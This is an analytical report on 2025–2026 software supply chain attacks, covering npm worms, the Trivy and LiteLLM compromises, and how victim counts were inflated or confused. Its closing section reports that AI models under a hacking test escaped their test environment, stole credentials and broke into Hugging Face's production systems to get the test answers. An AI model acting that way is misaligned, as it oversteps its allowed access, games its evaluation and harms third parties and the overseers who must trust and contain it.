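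One week later, an attacker used a single hijacked account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. Many of the packages were charting tools from the AntV collection. Together, the packages normally had about 16 million downloads a week, according to VPN Central's *Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Unit 42 found that on 1 June an intruder used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of the company's packages.

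The largest of the 2026 waves described here, ChainDrop, began on 4 August. An intruder took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains keyv and several related packages that programs use to store temporary data. The first malicious release appeared at 09:35 UTC, and in under four hours the worm had reached hundreds of packages belonging to other people. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm Package Hijacked in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that the worm's code was heavily based on the version released in May. Anyone could have used that version to build ChainDrop, so similar code is no longer good evidence that the same people are behind two waves.

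Two smaller incidents followed. Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026) reports that in September, 111 days after the AntV wave, someone uploaded four packages containing the same malicious file. In October an intruder published one malicious version of a package from Tensorlake, a cloud company. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) links this incident to ChainDrop.

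### What the ChainDrop headlines counted

Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 malicious versions by early afternoon on the first day. Likhith works for StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for build pipelines. Eleven of the packages were Wray's, and the worm infected the other 433. The version count is much higher because the worm republished many old releases of the same packages, as SecurityWeek's *Over 400 NPM Packages Infected in ChainDrop Supply Chain Attack* explains.

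Even 444 is a poor guide to the number of victims. npm groups related packages under a publisher's prefix, and three prefixes account for 293 of the 433 packages that the worm infected. One of them, used by the software company ServiceTitan, had 141. If the worm had instead found the publishing key of a company with two packages, the total would have been much lower for the same number of break-ins. Likhith's list covers more than a dozen organisations, and the worm must have had a working publishing key for each. Investigators don't usually get such strong evidence of compromise so quickly, but this worm left a public record each time it used a stolen key to publish.

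TechRadar's headline figure of more than 1,300 packages seems to be a count of versions, not packages. The article quotes the security company Aikido as finding "at least 868 packages (across 1381 versions)". CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly refers to over 1,300 package *versions*. Aikido found nearly twice as many packages as StepSecurity but far fewer versions. A later count alone cannot explain this, so the two companies probably used different rules for what to include.

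The most dramatic figure, two billion monthly installs, comes from Muncaster (2026), *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. It counts how often people and machines normally download all versions of the affected packages. Likhith's weekly figures for Wray's 11 packages add up to 515 million, or about 2.2 billion in a 30-day month, so those packages alone account for the headline figure. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* also ties the two billion to the core packages. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* shortened the claim to packages "with over 2 billion downloads", which a reader could easily mistake for the number of copies of the worm.

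The total also counts the same installation several times, because file-entry-cache requires flat-cache, which requires keyv, so one installation can add three downloads. Their weekly totals are close, at 148, 150 and 154 million. For this reason, Antipov warns against treating the number of downloads as the number of infected computers. The total also depends on which packages and dates are counted. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*, for example, gives a figure of 1.3 billion downloads a month.

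### How many malicious copies people downloaded

Nobody appears to have published a count of the malicious copies downloaded, although npm's logs should contain one. Normal traffic gives a rough upper limit for keyv. Its malicious version was the default for about 100 minutes, or 1 per cent of a week. At the average rate, npm would have delivered about 1.5 million copies of keyv, across all versions, in that time, though a Tuesday morning may be busier than average.

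The malicious share was probably much smaller. By default, npm accepts newer versions only within the same major version, so a project that depended on keyv 5 would not have received the malicious release, which the intruder had numbered 6.0.0. The malicious releases of some of Wray's other packages were numbered as ordinary updates, so existing projects would have been more likely to install them.

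Automated systems also inflate download counts. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes an attacker who published hundreds of harmless versions of a package before adding malware. Mirrors and security scanners fetched each new version, which helped push the package past 50,000 downloads in three days. At a similar rate per version, ChainDrop's 2,212 versions could have drawn more than 100,000 downloads without reaching any victims.

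To find where the worm had run, Likhith also searched about 44,000 public build runs from an eight-hour period for connections to the worm's server and found 15. Five were StepSecurity's own tests, and the other ten came from Backstage, an open-source toolkit for building internal websites for programmers. The Backstage jobs had no stored secrets, and Likhith found no evidence that Backstage had lost any credentials.

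Backstage had a lockfile, which fixes the exact version of every dependency, but the affected tests did not use it. They checked whether a new user could build an application from the latest versions, so they downloaded those from npm. One test contacted the worm's server about five minutes after keyv 6.0.0 appeared.

The sample of 44,000 runs included only one affected project, which is reassuring, but it covers only public projects that had installed StepSecurity's tool. Private company pipelines, which it excludes, probably hold more valuable keys. Unit 42 saw the worm run in 10 environments and later recorded victims on four continents connecting to a replacement server that the attackers had set up that afternoon. Unit 42 also found 453 public repositories that matched the worm's way of storing stolen data, but they belonged to only five accounts.

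| ChainDrop figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2 billion a month | Normal downloads of the core packages, in all versions |
| 444 or 868 packages | Packages with at least one malicious version |
| 2,212 or 1,381 versions | Malicious releases available to download |
| 453 repositories | Apparent stores of stolen data, under five accounts |
| More than a dozen organisations | Publishers whose credentials the worm used |
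| 10 environments | Places where Unit 42 saw the worm run |

### The chalk and debug hijack

A week before Shai-Hulud appeared, an attacker controlled far more popular packages but stole almost nothing. On 8 September 2025, after a deceptive message tricked the developer Josh Junon, the attacker published malicious versions of 18 of his packages, including chalk and debug. BeyondMachines' *Major NPM supply chain attack compromises 18 popular packages, injects cryptocurrency-stealing malware* reports that these packages normally received more than 2.6 billion downloads a week. That is about five times the traffic of Wray's packages, which received two billion downloads a month.

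The code tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments and did not spread itself or collect keys. It could steal money only if a website included the malicious version and a visitor made a cryptocurrency payment before the site's owner removed that version. Early reports put the theft at under $50.

In *We Got Lucky*, Eriksen calls the episode a disaster that almost happened. That is fair because the attacker could have used the same access to steal developers' credentials. A week later, Shai-Hulud stole credentials through less popular packages and caused more lasting trouble. Judging by these two cases, what the malicious code does matters more than how many people normally download the package.

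### Why the classic worm model does not fit

Earlier worms spread by scanning the internet. Code Red infected about 359,000 web servers in under 14 hours in July 2001. Slammer infected some 75,000 machines running Microsoft's database software in January 2003, most of them within ten minutes. Each infected computer picked addresses at random and attacked whatever it found there. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described Code Red's growth with an equation long used for epidemics:

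da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, *t* is time in hours, and da/dt is how fast that share grows. *K* is the number of machines that one infected machine compromises per hour at the start, when nearly all its targets are clean. As the worm spreads, more of its attacks hit machines that are already infected, which the equation accounts for with the factor (1 − a), the share still clean.

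The time needed to grow from one share, a₁, to another, a₂, is:

t = (1/K) · ln[ (a₂/(1 − a₂)) ÷ (a₁/(1 − a₁)) ]

For Code Red, K was about 1.8 per hour. Going from 1 per cent infected to 50 per cent raises the ratio of infected to clean machines from 1/99 to 1, a factor of 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and dividing that by 1.8 gives a growth time of about 2.6 hours. Slammer initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, a K of about 290 per hour. At that rate the same growth would take less than a minute, although Slammer soon slowed as it clogged the networks it used.

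The equation suits random scanning because every infected machine has roughly the same chance of finding any vulnerable one. K depends on how fast the worm scans and how common vulnerable machines are, and neither changes much in the first few hours.

Infected machines on npm have very unequal chances of spreading a worm. Most hold no publishing key, but a single key may give access to 141 packages. In Likhith's timeline of ChainDrop, the worm had infected 53 packages under the listed publishers' prefixes by 10:37. Two minutes later it began publishing 152 more under two prefixes. The size of that jump depended on whose credentials the worm had just found, and no value of K would have predicted it.

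npm can also stop a worm centrally. It can withdraw the infected releases and cancel the stolen keys, which would reduce K to almost nothing. Nobody had that power over Code Red, because each server's owner had to install the repair.

For npm, it is more useful to calculate how many new publishers each infected publisher infects before the registry removes the malicious releases, because a delay of minutes can decide the size of an outbreak. As an invented example, suppose that 600 machines an hour run one publisher's infected packages, and one machine in 200 holds a usable publishing key. That produces three new infected publishers an hour. If npm removes the releases after ten minutes, each infected publisher infects an average of 0.5 others, and the outbreak dies out. If removal takes an hour, the number of newly infected publishers triples with each round.

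### How much of npm a few accounts can reach

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known measurement of npm's dependencies, but its data end in 2018. Installing an average package then meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The 20 most influential maintainers could together reach more than half of the registry through direct and indirect dependencies.

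This measures exposure in the widest sense because it assumes a malicious update would pass through every link. ChainDrop's 6.0.0 release shows how version rules can stop an update from passing through a link.

The recent attacks provide newer figures, though only for particular accounts. According to *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), 1,703 packages depend on keyv. That is few for a package with 154 million downloads a week, so a handful of very popular dependents must account for much of the traffic. Junon's 18 hijacked packages averaged 144 million downloads a week each, while the 323 in the AntV wave averaged only about 50,000. An attacker who took over the AntV account therefore got many more packages but far fewer total downloads. Neither package counts nor download counts show how many users held publishing keys of their own, which a worm needs to spread.

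### Losses and clean-up

The clearest financial loss linked to these worms is the theft from Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency. In December 2025, thieves published a malicious version of its browser extension and took about $8.5 million from some 2,500 wallets. Trust Wallet itself concluded that the November worm was probably responsible, because the worm had exposed the company's GitHub secrets, including a key for publishing the extension in Google's Chrome store. The timing supports the company's conclusion.

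The theft came about a month after the leak, when most news coverage of the worm had ended. A count of victims made in November would have listed Trust Wallet as one of hundreds, with no financial loss. The stolen money belonged to the company's customers, who may never have heard of npm. No comparable theft seems to have emerged from ChainDrop, but only four months have passed, and attackers may still use the stolen credentials.

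Clean-up costs are harder to find. The incident response company Sygnia has handled cases in which a victim had published infected packages and also used them in its own systems. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that restoring a rebuilt system could then restart the infection. Such a company has to delete the bad packages, rebuild its pipelines from clean sources, and replace every key those pipelines could read.

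Even replacing keys involved some risk. Likhith warned that ChainDrop installed a program that checked a stolen GitHub key every minute and ran more of the attacker's code if the owner cancelled the key. SecurityWeek reported that another security company, Socket, found that the program only deleted its own records and stopped. Unit 42 found the program in its sample but nothing that would start it. Victims had little time to work out which description applied to them, so the safest course was to remove the program before cancelling any keys.

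### How npm changed its publishing rules

After the first Shai-Hulud attack, GitHub announced that developers publishing from their own computers would need a second login step and that publishing keys would expire after seven days. It planned to cancel its older type of key in mid-November, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). It also promoted trusted publishing, in which a build pipeline receives temporary permission for each release instead of storing a long-lived key that could be stolen.

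npm introduced stronger measures in 2026. On 19 May, the day of the AntV wave, it cancelled all keys that could publish without the second login step, according to VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. In June, npm began locking influential accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address, to give maintainers time to respond if their accounts were hijacked, GitHub reports. In July, version 12 of the npm program, which developers use to install packages, turned off installation scripts by default, according to *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026).

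At the end of that month, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would scan every new release before making it available, which would usually take about five minutes. ChainDrop began a week later, so it was an early test of most of these changes.

| Change | How it bore on ChainDrop |
|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | The intruder used it, through Wray's GitHub account |
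| Optional second approval for each release (May 2026) | Should have blocked releases from any publisher who had turned it on |
| Installation scripts off by default (July 2026) | Should have protected users who had upgraded and kept the default |
| Three-day wait before GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, proposes a new version (July 2026) | Long enough for npm to withdraw most of the malicious releases |
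| Scanning before release (July 2026) | Did not stop the outbreak |

Trusted publishing did not stop the malicious release of keyv. The intruder changed the code before keyv's real pipeline built it, so npm attached a valid and accurate signed record of where the release came from. Trusted publishing removes the stored keys that a worm would search for, but it does not help when somebody takes over an account that controls what the pipeline publishes.

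The scanning failures are less excusable. GitHub may not have been scanning every package by 4 August, but the four packages that passed the scanner in September contained a file that security companies had publicly identified months earlier. Woollacott reports that Charlie Eriksen of Aikido thinks a scanner cannot catch everything but should have caught this.

The September and October waves were far smaller than ChainDrop, possibly because the new rules are working. But two incidents are weak evidence, and the attackers may have hijacked accounts with fewer packages or less reach. The Tensorlake version still relied on an installation script three months after npm had turned such scripts off by default, so its author presumably expected many machines to be running older versions of npm.

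## The Trivy and LiteLLM compromises of 2026: competing victim counts

Two months before the Mini Shai-Hulud worm reached TanStack, the criminal group TeamPCP stole credentials through Trivy, a program companies use to check software for security flaws. The group then published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to many AI providers. Public figures for the campaign's size range from about 1,000 to 500,000, mainly because they count different things.

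### From a security scanner to an AI gateway

Trivy is a free tool from Aqua Security that many organisations run in their build pipelines, alongside the credentials for their cloud servers and publishing accounts. In late February 2026 an intruder stole a powerful credential for the system that builds Trivy. Aqua changed its credentials on 1 March but later realised that this had not locked the intruder out, according to CyberScoop's *Experts warn of a ‘loud and aggressive’ extortion wave following Trivy hack* (2026). SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, explains in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that Aqua did not replace all the credentials at once, so the intruder may have seen some of the new ones. SOCRadar attributes the original theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and says TeamPCP used the remaining access about three weeks later.

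On 19 March TeamPCP published a malicious Trivy release. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system, according to Datadog Security Labs (2026). A pipeline could therefore receive malicious code even if its configured version had not changed in months. The code collected credentials from the pipeline's memory and files and sent them to the attackers.

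LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up the malicious one. Legit Security's *When Your Scanner Becomes the Weapon* reports that this exposed LiteLLM's key for publishing on PyPI. On 24 March, malicious version 1.82.7 appeared there at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. One account says LiteLLM's compromised build system published both versions, but LiteLLM's own incident report says the attackers bypassed that system and uploaded them directly. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found no matching release in the project's public code, which fits better with a direct upload.

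LiteLLM gives programmers one way to call models from OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other providers. A company can also run it as a gateway, a server that forwards requests from all the company's programs to the right provider. The gateway needs a key for every provider the company uses. A thief with those keys could run models at the company's expense and perhaps read data the company had stored with a provider. Trend Micro says such services concentrate AI and cloud credentials, although it found that TeamPCP had not specifically targeted AI systems.

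The malicious versions also searched for cloud keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They reached some people who had never chosen LiteLLM, because many projects depend on it indirectly through popular AI tools such as MLflow and CrewAI.

A bug in the malicious code exposed the attack. The code in LiteLLM version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, and each run started Python again, so copies multiplied until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts how a programmer named McMahon traced his frozen machine to the package and published his findings on FutureSearch's website. The malicious code in XZ Utils was also found because it slowed a computer down.

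### Two download counts and several closing times

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions over 46 minutes in PyPI's public download logs. According to FutureSearch, that period ended at 11:25 UTC, when PyPI stopped further downloads by quarantining the versions. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours 32 minutes.

The two closing times are incompatible. PyPI says the first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, or 11:58 at the earliest. That is 33 minutes after PyPI acted on the problem, according to FutureSearch. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so the duration it gives deserves more weight, but SOCRadar also uses a short period of about 40 minutes. Legit Security gives five and a half hours. It may be counting to the end of the period LiteLLM told users to check, which was 16:00, long after the quarantine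 by either account. Nobody seems to have reconciled the short and long durations.

Both download counts could still be right if FutureSearch only got the closing time wrong. Its 46,996 downloads would then have come in the first 46 minutes of PyPI's 152-minute window, at about 1,020 a minute, and the other 72,000 or so in the remaining 106 minutes, at about 680 a minute. Neither source explains why downloads would have slowed by a third.

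PyPI used its own download count to estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs had no fixed version and took the newest one. The library normally has 15 million to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. The malicious versions had 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute, which is 46 per cent of the usual rate. The reasoning is sound, since hardly anyone would deliberately request a version released minutes earlier.

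However, this percentage depends on the assumed usual download rate. News reports put LiteLLM's traffic at 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 2,360 a minute, which would lower the share to 33 per cent. Traffic on a Tuesday can also differ a good deal from the weekly average. Comparing malicious with safe downloads over the same 152 minutes would avoid the need to assume a usual rate.

The same arithmetic rules out SOCRadar's statement that 40 minutes of exposure meant hundreds of thousands of automated installs. At 3.4 million downloads a day, *all* versions of LiteLLM together would have had about 94,000 in that time.

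FutureSearch also found that 2,337 packages on PyPI listed LiteLLM as a dependency, and that 2,054 of them (88 per cent) allowed the malicious versions. That share is about twice the one PyPI reported for installs. The two figures are compatible because a package may allow any recent version of LiteLLM while its users have lockfiles that hold them to an older one.

### Why a download is not a victim

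The malicious code in LiteLLM version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the library's gateway component, so a developer who used it just to call a model was safe. In version 1.82.8, the malicious code ran whenever Python started. FutureSearch counted 14,532 downloads of version 1.82.7 and 32,464 of version 1.82.8.

Pip, Python's standard installer, accounted for 23,142 downloads of LiteLLM 1.82.8. FutureSearch counts each one as an environment where the malware ran, but download logs can't establish that, because they include repeated builds by the same pipeline and copies fetched by security researchers. Another 8,901 downloads used a different installer, uv, and many of those machines would have run the malware the next time they started Python. The number of infected environments could therefore be above or below 23,142.

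Even where the malware ran, the loss depended on what it could read. Many pipelines start a temporary machine, install everything, run a test and delete the machine. The thieves got nothing they could use from a machine that held no credentials, but a single download onto a machine that held a key to the company's whole cloud account could do more harm than thousands of others.

### Half a million uploads, machines or credentials

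The largest figure, 500,000, has appeared with three different units. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, sources told the news site BleepingComputer that there had been about 500,000 "data exfils", or transfers of stolen data, many of them duplicates. BleepingComputer could not confirm the number, according to Fixed Intel's copy of its article, *Popular LiteLLM PyPI package compromised in TeamPCP supply chain attack*. Unit 42 later cited sources such as vx-underground, which collects malware, who believed attackers had stolen more than 300 gigabytes of data from 500,000 infected machines.

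In August, Australian police announced the arrest of two alleged members of TeamPCP. The police estimated that the group had stolen more than half a million *credentials* and at least 300 gigabytes of data, according to the transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). The three totals use different units, so they need not match. The police may have made their own count, but it seems more likely that at least two of the figures repeat the same rumour with different units.

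The 500,000 figure is least plausible as a count of machines, at least for LiteLLM, because the malicious versions were downloaded only about 119,000 times. Some companies may have copied one download to many computers, but Trivy would probably have to account for most of the 500,000.

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, gave a smaller figure with a clearer origin. Its chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, said at a briefing in late March that the company knew of "over 1,000 impacted SaaS environments" dealing with the Trivy campaign. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers use over the internet, and an environment is usually one customer's part of it. A company may have several environments, so the figure is not a count of companies. Carmakal did not define "impacted", which could mean anything from replacing keys as a precaution to finding an intruder.

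He expected the total to grow by "another 500, another 1,000, maybe another 10,000". CyberScoop's subheading used the highest of these figures, reporting a possible 10,000 victims. The original thousand is better read as a minimum, because the company that reported it could see only part of the damage a few days after it began, although *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) treated it as the first authoritative measure of the campaign.

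The police also used the number 1,000, this time for organisations that the group had "potentially compromised". The same officer dropped the "potentially" when answering a question minutes later. The Reuters report by Vicens (2026), *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*, refers to thousands of businesses.

### The organisations in the stolen files

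In August 2026 CloudSEK, another threat intelligence company, published a searchable list of more than 2,500 organisations that the attack might have exposed. It had obtained about 434,000 files that the attackers had apparently captured, and worked out where they came from using details such as machine names and programmers' email addresses. The Hacker News, in *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026), correctly describes the 434,000 as files and warns that the totals are not a count of victims. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* calls them 434,000 pipelines. One pipeline can produce many files, so the number of pipelines was probably much lower.

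SOCRadar's check of the individual records suggests that CloudSEK was mostly wrong to attribute the exposure to LiteLLM. Of the 2,188 organisations SOCRadar examined, 2,085 (95 per cent) already appeared in the data before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions came out, and 103 first appeared on or after that day. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. SecurityWeek later added a note about SOCRadar's finding but has kept its headline attributing the exposure to LiteLLM.

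The data may understate LiteLLM's part, though, because it consists of files from build pipelines, where Trivy normally runs. People also install LiteLLM on laptops and servers, and a developer whose keys were stolen from a laptop might not appear in the data.

The number of secrets listed for each organisation is a poor measure of harm too. One row lists 3,459 secrets from six files, which could be a single printout of a system's settings. Volkswagen's row lists no secrets, despite 2,242 recorded pipeline runs. SOCRadar rates 56 per cent of its matches as high confidence, but the rating covers only how sure it is about whose systems a file came from.

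| Figure | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 46,996 | FutureSearch | Downloads of malicious LiteLLM versions in 46 minutes |
| More than 119,000 | PyPI | Downloads of the same versions in 2 hours 32 minutes |
| About 500,000 | BleepingComputer's sources | Transfers of stolen data, including duplicates |
| More than 1,000 | Mandiant | Customer environments dealing with the Trivy campaign |
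| More than 2,500 | CloudSEK | Organisations that captured files may have come from |
| More than 1,000 | Australian police | Organisations potentially compromised across the campaign |

None of these figures measures the harm done. CloudSEK's list is stronger evidence than the download counts because somebody had captured the files. Mandiant's figure may include many confirmed compromises, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

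### Confirmed losses

The European Commission's loss is the best documented. According to CERT-EU (2026), the Commission received the malicious version of Trivy through its normal updates, and on 19 March an attacker obtained a key to its Amazon cloud account. The attacker began searching for more secrets the same day. The attacker also created a second key under an existing user's name to avoid notice. Security staff received alerts on 24 March, and the Commission shut off the access the next day.

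By then the intruder had copied about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, or 340 gigabytes uncompressed. It came from the service that hosts websites on europa.eu and related to up to 71 of the service's clients, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 at other EU bodies. ShinyHunters, an extortion group, published the data on 28 March. It included names, usernames and email addresses, along with nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most of those were automatic notices with little in them, but some quoted messages from members of the public.

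The intruder altered no websites and took none offline. The stolen key could have given access to other Commission accounts, though CERT-EU found no sign that anyone had tried this. The damage is therefore a permanent loss of privacy for the people in the files, plus the work of investigating the intrusion. The theft of this one key could add 1, 30 or 71 victims to a tally, depending on whether one counts the Commission, EU bodies or hosting clients.

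It is also unclear who carried out the theft. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) notes that TeamPCP may have passed its access to ShinyHunters, or ShinyHunters may have handled only the extortion.

Mercor, which recruits contractors to help train AI models, was the first company to disclose that the campaign had reached it. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Hartman reports that another extortion group, LAPSUS$, published samples of Mercor's internal messages and two videos of contractors talking with AI systems. The exposed material reportedly includes passports and recorded interviews, and an estimated 30,000 or more contractors were affected. A law firm began looking into a class action within days, but firms often do this to find clients, so it isn't evidence of what anyone lost. Fraudsters could still use stolen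 passport scans for years.

Hartman also describes a breach at Sportradar, a Swiss sports data company, that exposed the details of about 26,000 users and 23,169 athlete records. The thieves also took 328 pairs of keys and secrets for its services, which might let them into the systems of Sportradar's partners. Hartman calls the breach confirmed, but relies on a third party's report.

Cisco's entry on CloudSEK's list has 327 exposed secrets, 1,900 pipeline runs and a high confidence rating. This is good evidence that the malware captured files from Cisco's systems, but it does not show whether anyone used the secrets or what Cisco lost as a result.

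The only public estimate of the total cost comes from the Australian police, who put the clean-up at hundreds of millions of dollars worldwide but gave no method. A total of $200 million, the lowest sum that fits the phrase, would average $200,000 across 1,000 organisations. That is believable for a large company that had to replace every key and rebuild its pipelines, but rather high as an average if many of the organisations were small. Police had seized 100 terabytes of data from one address and expected to find more victims in it.

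### The theft of GitHub's internal code

On 18 May 2026 GitHub discovered that an intruder had compromised an employee's computer through an extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension was a malicious version of Nx Console, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026). Krishnasamy, Malik and Lopez de Toledo Soler (2026) report in *The Rise of TeamPCP and the Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that TeamPCP claimed responsibility and advertised the stolen data for sale. They attribute the Mini Shai-Hulud worm to the same group.

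The commonly cited figure of about 3,800 stolen repositories came from the attacker. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) calls that claim "directionally consistent" with its investigation, which suggests the figure is roughly right but not confirmed. The Canadian alert, issued nine days after GitHub's first statement, gives the number as fact.

GitHub said the theft involved only its internal repositories. It had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' code stored on the site, which would have been a far larger loss. Some internal repositories contained customer information, such as excerpts from support conversations, and GitHub promised to notify anyone it found was affected.

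Eight days after the discovery, GitHub replaced the signing key for GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of its product that companies run on their own computers. The key proves that an update comes from GitHub. Someone who stole it could make a malicious update that passed this check, although customers would still have to download and install it. GitHub described the change as a precaution and said all updates on its site were valid. Administrators had to install the new public key themselves, or their systems would reject future updates.

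Stolen source code sometimes contains passwords or keys that programmers left in it, and a thief can use those at once. Its configuration files show how the company's systems connect, which helps an intruder who gets in later by some other route. The code may also reveal flaws, such as a place where a website's programmer forgot to check the user's permissions, while an attacker without the code has to guess how the site handles an unusual request.

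It is debatable how much the theft of GitHub's code adds to this last risk. Much of the world's most important software is public, and its security does not depend on keeping the code secret. GitHub also knows its own code better than a thief does, and can look for the same flaws first. Still, fewer outsiders have read private code and found its mistakes. GitHub told Enterprise Server customers to prepare for more frequent security updates over the coming months, so it probably expected to find flaws that needed fixing. It also gave "the advent of AI technologies" as one reason for caution.

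If an attacker finds a flaw in stolen code and uses it a year later, the victim may never connect the attack to the theft, because the attack leaves the same traces as if the attacker had found the flaw by trial and error.

### How long stolen keys stay dangerous

In *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), issued on 2 July, the FBI warned organisations to treat the stolen data and credentials as "a persistent risk". It expected groups working with TeamPCP to use them long after the original thefts.

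Obsidian Security's *The Impact of the Trivy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that within hours of releasing the malicious version of Trivy, attackers began checking which stolen keys still worked. By early April, Obsidian had seen stolen credentials used to enter companies' Slack and Microsoft accounts.

Other stolen credentials took longer to cause harm. TeamPCP had an arrangement with a ransomware group called Vect, whose partners break into organisations, lock their files and demand payment. On 3 April, Hartman knew of no confirmed attack resulting from this arrangement. By August, according to SOCRadar, the security company Sophos had confirmed at least one Vect attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. SOCRadar had also seen a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of compressed data from the campaign, and arresting the thieves would not recover any copies already sold.

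The danger varies with the kind of credential. SOCRadar found login tokens from 1,001 organisations, the most common type in the data. Many such tokens expire within minutes or hours, so most were probably useless by the time a broker offered them for sale. Private keys from 481 organisations and Amazon cloud keys from 321 are more worrying, because they often work until someone revokes them. SOCRadar also found OpenAI keys from 157 organisations, but its data comes mostly from the Trivy compromise, so it is weak evidence of how many AI keys the malicious LiteLLM versions took.

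Even a security company can find it hard to shut out an intruder. Aqua's replacement of its keys on 1 March was incomplete, which left TeamPCP enough access to compromise Trivy, and every later loss in this chain followed from that.

### Waiting before installing new releases

PyPI advises developers to set their installation tools to ignore releases less than a few days old, such as three. The FBI suggests seven days. Either waiting period would have blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM, which PyPI quarantined in under three hours. It would also have blocked a malicious version of Telnyx, another Python package that TeamPCP compromised that week, which stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes.

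Waiting three days before installing a new version gives security researchers time to find malicious code, but it helps only if they find it before the delay ends. Researchers scan new packages without waiting for users to install them, and in the Telnyx case their reports triggered an automatic quarantine. Users also detect attacks: McMahon noticed the LiteLLM attack because he had installed the new version and his computer froze, and PyPI received 13 reports from users. If everyone waited three days, an attack that researchers missed might go unnoticed until the fourth.

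Waiting also delays fixes for known flaws. PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with a tool that checks for security fixes, and notes that two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt these fixes from the delay by default.

Waiting a few days before installing new versions would not have stopped the backdoors in Orion and XZ Utils, which went unnoticed for months and weeks respectively. An age limit alone would not have stopped all of the Trivy attack either, because TeamPCP had moved existing version labels to malicious code. A pipeline could request a version that was months old and still receive that code. To guard against this, the FBI advises identifying each component by a fingerprint calculated from its contents, which changes if anyone alters the code.

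## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: what was reached and what was left intact

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems to obtain the test answers. Like TeamPCP, which had compromised Trivy four months earlier, the models collected many credentials, but apparently only to get closer to the answers. Within two days, they had administrator rights in parts of Hugging Face's internal network. The confirmed damage is small, though much of that judgement rests on investigators having looked for further damage and not found it.

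### How the public account changed

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days after cutting off the intruder's access. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company had worked out that the intruder was an autonomous agent system, in which AI models choose and carry out their own steps, but did not know which models were involved or who was running them. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data.

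OpenAI did not recognise its own models in this description. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. Three days later, while investigating suspicious activity in its research systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. That was how OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

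OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its models were involved. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and said they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. The admission added little to the list of what the intruder had reached, but it made a later sale of the stolen keys less likely. OpenAI also had some of the files its agents had saved and could tell Hugging Face their contents.

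Hugging Face's second account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, changed the damage estimate more than the admission had. It traced the agents' steps from 9 to 13 July. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets that appeared to be connected with two hacking tests, ExploitGym and CyberGym, and some operational records of searches on the dataset server. They also got further into the company's systems than the first notice suggested, reaching the one that holds its source code.

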